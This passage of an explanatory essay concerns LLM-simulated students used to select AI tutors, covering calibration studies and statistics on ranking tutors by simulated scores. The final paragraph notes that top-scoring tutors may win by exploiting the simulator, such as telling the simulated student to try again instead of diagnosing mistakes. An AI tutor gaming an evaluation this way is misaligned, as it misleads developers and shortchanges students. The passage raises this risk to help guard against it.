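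Calibrating the simulator on real responses is the remedy with the most evidence. After training on real conversations, the simulated student did the same kind of thing as the real one, such as answering or asking for help, in about 67% of turns, up from 50%. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 produced realistic patterns of programming errors only when it received descriptions of common errors and their frequencies. Do and colleagues also trained models to respond selectively to feedback. In the best case, this widened the gap between the models' responses to relevant and other feedback by 56 percentage points, but the training examples were synthetic and reflected a theory of how students behave.

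All these improvements concern the simulator, and most rely on records of ordinary lessons. Developers could check the simulator more directly by giving several versions of the tutor, including the highest-scoring one, to small groups of students and comparing real gains with simulated ones. If a simulated difference of 4 points usually corresponds to a real difference of 2, they can halve the other predictions. If simulated and real differences are unrelated, they should stop using the simulator to choose tutors.

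### The case for simulators

The strongest practical argument for simulators is that the alternative is often no test at all. Trials with real students take months, and every poor version of a tutor gives some student a poor lesson. Scarlatos and colleagues, whose results are among the most critical of simulators, still say that simulators could let human tutors practice safely and spare students some risky experiments. They recommend thorough trials with real students before any tutor is widely used. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost) reports that Microsoft similarly presents StudentSim as an inexpensive early signal before such trials, not as a classroom product.

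Some simulated students have also passed harder tests. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes older programs that either learn explicit rules from interaction or represent errors as systematic faults in a procedure. These are laborious to build and don't extend easily to open-ended subjects. But according to *TutorGym* (2025), several simulated learners have predicted the results of experiments, and some reproduced students' learning curves without being fitted to student data. When *TutorGym* appeared, no one had directly compared their learning curves with those of language-model students.

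Defenders can also point out that a simulator only has to rank tutors correctly. If its errors were as large as the true differences between tutors, it would still put two randomly chosen tutors in the right order 75% of the time. The version with the best simulated score out of 100 would have a true lead of 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 if the choice were made with perfect knowledge. A tutor can therefore have only half its predicted lead and still provide about 70% of the available benefit.

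If the simulator reduces 100 versions to five and an accurate trial with students picks the best of those, the expected lead rises to about 2.3 points. This again assumes that the simulator's errors are independent of how a tutor teaches. If all five finalists reached the top by telling the simulated student to try again, the trial would include no tutor that diagnoses mistakes. Developers can guard against this by picking finalists that teach in different ways, even if some score lower in the simulation.
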